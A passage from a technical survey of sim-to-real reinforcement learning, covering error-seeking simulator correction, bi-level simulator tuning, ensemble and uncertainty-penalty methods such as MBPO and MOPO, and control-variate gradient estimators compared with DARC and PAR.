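The theorem, which Dann and colleagues call a duality, is an upper bound and holds in only one direction. If no policy can collect much error, every policy's simulated return is nearly right. But a policy that collects a lot of error may still have an accurate simulated return, because errors can cancel out or have no effect on reward. In the room with the television, if the simulator couldn't reproduce static, the error-seeking policy would earn reward for watching it. The bound is also loose where L is large, such as when a hopper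 is about to fall.

In practice, nobody knows W, so a neural network estimates it. Dann and colleagues call this network a critic, though it scores transitions and does not predict returns. The training loop is:

1. Collect transitions from the target.
2. Train the critic to give real transitions higher scores than simulated ones.
3. Adjust the simulator to raise the scores of its own transitions.
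4. Collect the next transitions where the critic finds the largest errors, and repeat.

One experiment used a two-dimensional world divided by a wall with a narrow gap, where a strong wind blew downwards. Random data rarely covered the gap. The critic identified the simulator's error there, later rounds collected many samples from the gap, and the final simulator reproduced the wind.

A larger test covered five control tasks with 3 to 23 state variables. Each had sensitive regions with abrupt dynamics, such as ground contact or joint limits, and the initial data was chosen to under-represent these regions. The table compares the resulting simulators with ones fitted to the initial data in the standard way.

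| Task | Error in all states, standard | Error in all states, game | Error in sensitive regions, standard | Error in sensitive regions, game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 0.055 | 0.076 | 0.178 | 0.081 |
| Reacher | 0.108 | 0.080 | 0.154 | 0.100 |
| Hopper | 0.100 | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.075 |
| Swimmer | 0.282 | 0.184 | 0.383 | 0.205 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.232 | 0.134 | 0.235 | 0.135 |

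The error in the sensitive regions was 1.55 to 2.2 times lower. On the pendulum, the fit was worse on average but much better in the sensitive regions, which is the intended trade-off. On the half-cheetah, the standard simulator was hardly worse in the sensitive regions than elsewhere, so the gain looks like a general improvement.

The comparison favours the new method, because the standard simulators were trained only on the biased data, while the new method could also collect transitions from any state. Training a standard simulator on the same number of randomly chosen extra transitions would show how much of the gain comes from choosing them well. Engineers also usually cannot place a physical robot in whichever state the method selects.

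Dann and colleagues then tested the simulators by training policies in them. On four tasks (balancing a pole on a cart, swinging it up, a pendulum and a reaching arm), they used each method to collect a million steps from the target and fit a simulator, then trained a new SAC policy in that simulator alone. Policies from the game-trained simulators came close to the best possible return on all four tasks. The baseline simulators, fitted in the standard way to data from a policy that was maximising the task's reward, produced useful policies on only one task.

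This is good evidence that correcting a simulator can prevent failures, with no ensemble or regularisation of the policy. It is less clear that the game prevented them, because the two methods differed in how they fitted the simulator and how they collected data. A policy that maximises reward soon collects data from only a narrow set of states. Fitting a standard simulator to the error-seeking policy's data would separate the two effects. A million steps may also be enough to learn such simple tasks directly on the target.

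### Tuning a simulator for the return on the target

A simulator can be inaccurate and still produce the right policy. The controller with one adjustable number, k, is an example. Its target multiplies the deviation by 1.2 at each step and applies corrections one step late, and the best k for the target is about 0.58. Suppose the simulator has no delay but has an adjustable growth factor, g. Training in it always gives k = g, because that removes the simulated deviation in one step. Setting g to the true value of 1.2 therefore produces a policy that is unstable on the target, while setting it to the false value of 0.58 produces the best policy.

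Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality*, turned this idea into an algorithm. An inner loop trains the policy in the simulator, and an outer loop changes the simulator's parameters to raise the policy's return on the target. The outer loop needs to know how the trained policy would change if the parameters did. Let φ be the policy's weights, p the simulator's parameters and F(φ, p) the gradient of the simulated return. Training stops where F(φ, p) = 0, and differentiating this condition gives

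dφ/dp = −(∂F/∂φ)⁻¹ · ∂F/∂p

Multiplying dφ/dp by the gradient of the real return with respect to φ shows which way to move p. In the example with k and g, the trained k always equals g, so dk/dg = 1 and the outer loop follows the slope of the target's cost.

One test of the method used a simulated quadcopter that had to hover at a chosen point. The training simulator started with half the correct mass, and the policy trained in it settled at the wrong position when run on the target system. After the outer loop adjusted the simulator's mass, the policy performed almost optimally, even though the mass had converged to an incorrect value.

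Correcting the mass error alone is weak evidence for the method, since weighing the quadcopter would also fix it. The target was a second copy of the same simulator, and fine-tuning the policy directly on the target also narrowed the gap. Anand and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept. The derivation also assumes that the simulator's transition probabilities change smoothly with its parameters, which is doubtful for tasks with hard contacts.

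A simulator tuned this way fits one task. With g = 0.58, the simulated deviation shrinks by itself, so an engineer using that simulator would wrongly conclude that the machine needs no controller. Several parameter settings can lead to the same policy, and Anand and colleagues suggest choosing the one that predicts the target best.

### Ensembles, penalties and short rollouts

Training can teach a controller to exploit errors in a learned simulator, as Ha and Schmidhuber's did when it extinguished fireballs. Methods from 2018 to 2020 introduced the safeguards against this that most later work builds on.

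Kurutach and colleagues trained a policy on a single learned model of a simulated swimmer. By the end of each round of policy training, the predicted return had risen but the real return had fallen. Their method, ME-TRPO, trains several networks on the same data, each with different starting weights and a different order of examples. A randomly chosen network predicts each simulated step, so the policy can't exploit one network's mistake over a long sequence of actions. Policy training stops when fewer than about 70 per cent of the networks predict that the policy is still improving, and the program then collects fresh data from the target.

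Returns improved as the ensemble grew from 1 network to 5, 10 and 20, most clearly on the half-cheetah and the ant. How the networks were combined also mattered. Using their mean or median prediction did not prevent overfitting on the half-cheetah, probably because an average behaves like another single model with fixed mistakes.

Kurutach and colleagues also tried stopping each round according to the policy's real return. This was too cautious and did worse than using the ensemble, because the policy explored too little, which led to a poor model. Some exploitation of the simulator during training can therefore be useful, if the policy then runs on the target and the new data are used to correct the simulator's errors. Refitting the simulator to the policy's own games had a similar benefit in Kieto's experiments.

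In PETS, also from 2018, Chua and colleagues planned actions with an ensemble of networks instead of training a policy. Each network predicts a mean and a spread for the next state. The spread covers randomness in the system itself, and differences between the networks indicate a lack of data.

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced MBPO, a method that trains a SAC policy on short rollouts, which are runs of simulated steps. Each rollout starts from a state that the policy visited in the real environment and stops after a few steps. If a simulator has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step, 95 per cent of five-step rollouts contain no error, compared with almost none of the 1,000-step ones. MBPO uses SAC's estimate of future return to account for the steps after a rollout ends.

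The theory behind MBPO did not at first support using the model. Its bound on the real return was highest for rollouts of length zero, because it assumed that the model's error grows quickly as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. Janner and colleagues measured this growth and found it was slower when the model had more data. With the measured rate in the bound, short rollouts became worthwhile. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, a 2024 follow-up, estimates where the model is reliable and varies the rollout length accordingly instead of fixing it.

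Short rollouts are less help when the policy can't collect new data. In this setting, called offline reinforcement learning, *MOPO* (2020) subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

penalised reward = predicted reward − λ · u(s, a)

where u is the largest spread that any network in the ensemble predicts. A policy then gains from an unfamiliar region only if the predicted reward there outweighs the uncertainty.

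Other methods penalise disagreement between the networks. *MOBODY* (2025), which learns offline from a mixture of target data and data with different dynamics, trains seven networks and penalises the standard deviation of their predictions. If two networks predict positions of 0 and 10, each with a spread of 1, the penalty in *MOPO* is 1, but a penalty based on disagreement is 5. Both penalties are small when all the networks confidently make the same error, and networks trained on the same data are likely to share some errors.

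Caution can also limit performance. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that *MOPO* often fails to match an expert's performance even when its data include that expert's decisions. A large λ keeps the policy close to familiar actions, while a small λ lets it exploit the model again.

Short rollouts are still used. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes implementations that train on 5 to 20 times as much simulated data as real data once the model is reliable enough. It calls the real transitions "essential anchors against model bias".

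### Mixing a little real data with much simulated data

Pooling real data with simulated data only partly corrects the simulator's errors. If an action is worth 100 on the target and 120 in the simulator, an equal mixture values it at 110, however much data there is. Hemo, Sefi and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*, measured this effect on a simulated humanoid. A tuned mixture gave the most accurate estimates of return when there was very little real data, but with a large share of simulated data, the error stopped falling at a level above what the real data alone achieved.

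A control variate avoids this bias. Let X be a noisy result from the target, such as the return of one episode, and Y the result of a matching episode in the simulator. The estimate is

Z = X − c(Y − E[Y])

where a large number of cheap simulated episodes supply E[Y]. The bracket averages zero, so Z has the same mean as X however wrong the simulator is. With the best choice of c, the variance of Z is (1 − ρ²) times that of X, where ρ is the correlation between X and Y. At ρ = 0.9 this leaves 19 per cent of the variance, which is like having five times as many real episodes. At ρ = 0 the simulator contributes nothing.

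*A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (Liu, Neary and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the policy gradient. Its method, MFPG, pairs each real episode with a simulated one that starts from the same state and uses the same random numbers to sample actions, which keeps the two correlated. MFPG also worked on a hopper whose simulator had the reward reversed, because a strong negative correlation is as useful as a positive one.

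Their main experiments gave every method 100 target steps per update and up to 100 times as many simulated ones. The target environments changed gravity for the hopper and friction for the walker and half-cheetah, to between 0.5 and 5 times the simulator's values. Each setting had 20 training runs. For changes of up to a factor of two, MFPG significantly beat training on target data alone in all eight hopper and walker settings. It made little difference on the half-cheetah, and at a factor of five the correlation largely disappeared.

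The rival methods use the simulated data directly and try to correct for the mismatch. DARC adjusts simulated rewards according to how realistic a transition looks, and PAR subtracts a penalty based on the estimated difference in dynamics. Liu and colleagues counted a collapse when a method's median final return was less than half that of training on target data alone.

| Method | Collapses in 15 main settings | Collapses in 24 further settings |
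| --- | --- | --- |
| MFPG | 1 | 1 |
| PAR | 1 | 3 |
| DARC | 5 | 7 |
| Simulated data only | 5 | 8 |

In the main settings, DARC collapsed as often as training on simulated data alone, despite its correction. PAR did much better and had the highest returns on the half-cheetah for changes of up to a factor of two, but it needed separate tuning for each task and failed badly at five times the friction. Liu and colleagues describe such methods as exploiting the simulated data aggressively. This sometimes gave them higher returns than MFPG when the simulator was helpful, as on the walker.

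All the methods in this comparison used REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient algorithm, although DARC and PAR were designed for SAC. That may have handicapped them, but Hemo and colleagues found a similar pattern with SAC. They fine-tuned simulator-trained ant and walker policies on targets with small, medium and large differences in dynamics. When the difference was small or medium, most methods performed about equally well. When it was large, PAR and plain mixing fell behind on both tasks. The control-variate method did best on the ant and tied for best on the walker with VGDF, which discards simulated transitions that look unrealistic.

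Both control-variate methods have to reset the simulator to states that occurred on the target. Liu and colleagues left out the ant task because they could not reliably reset its contact forces. Resetting is harder with a physical robot, because its sensors may not measure the full state. In both studies, the "real" system was a second simulator whose state the program could read directly.
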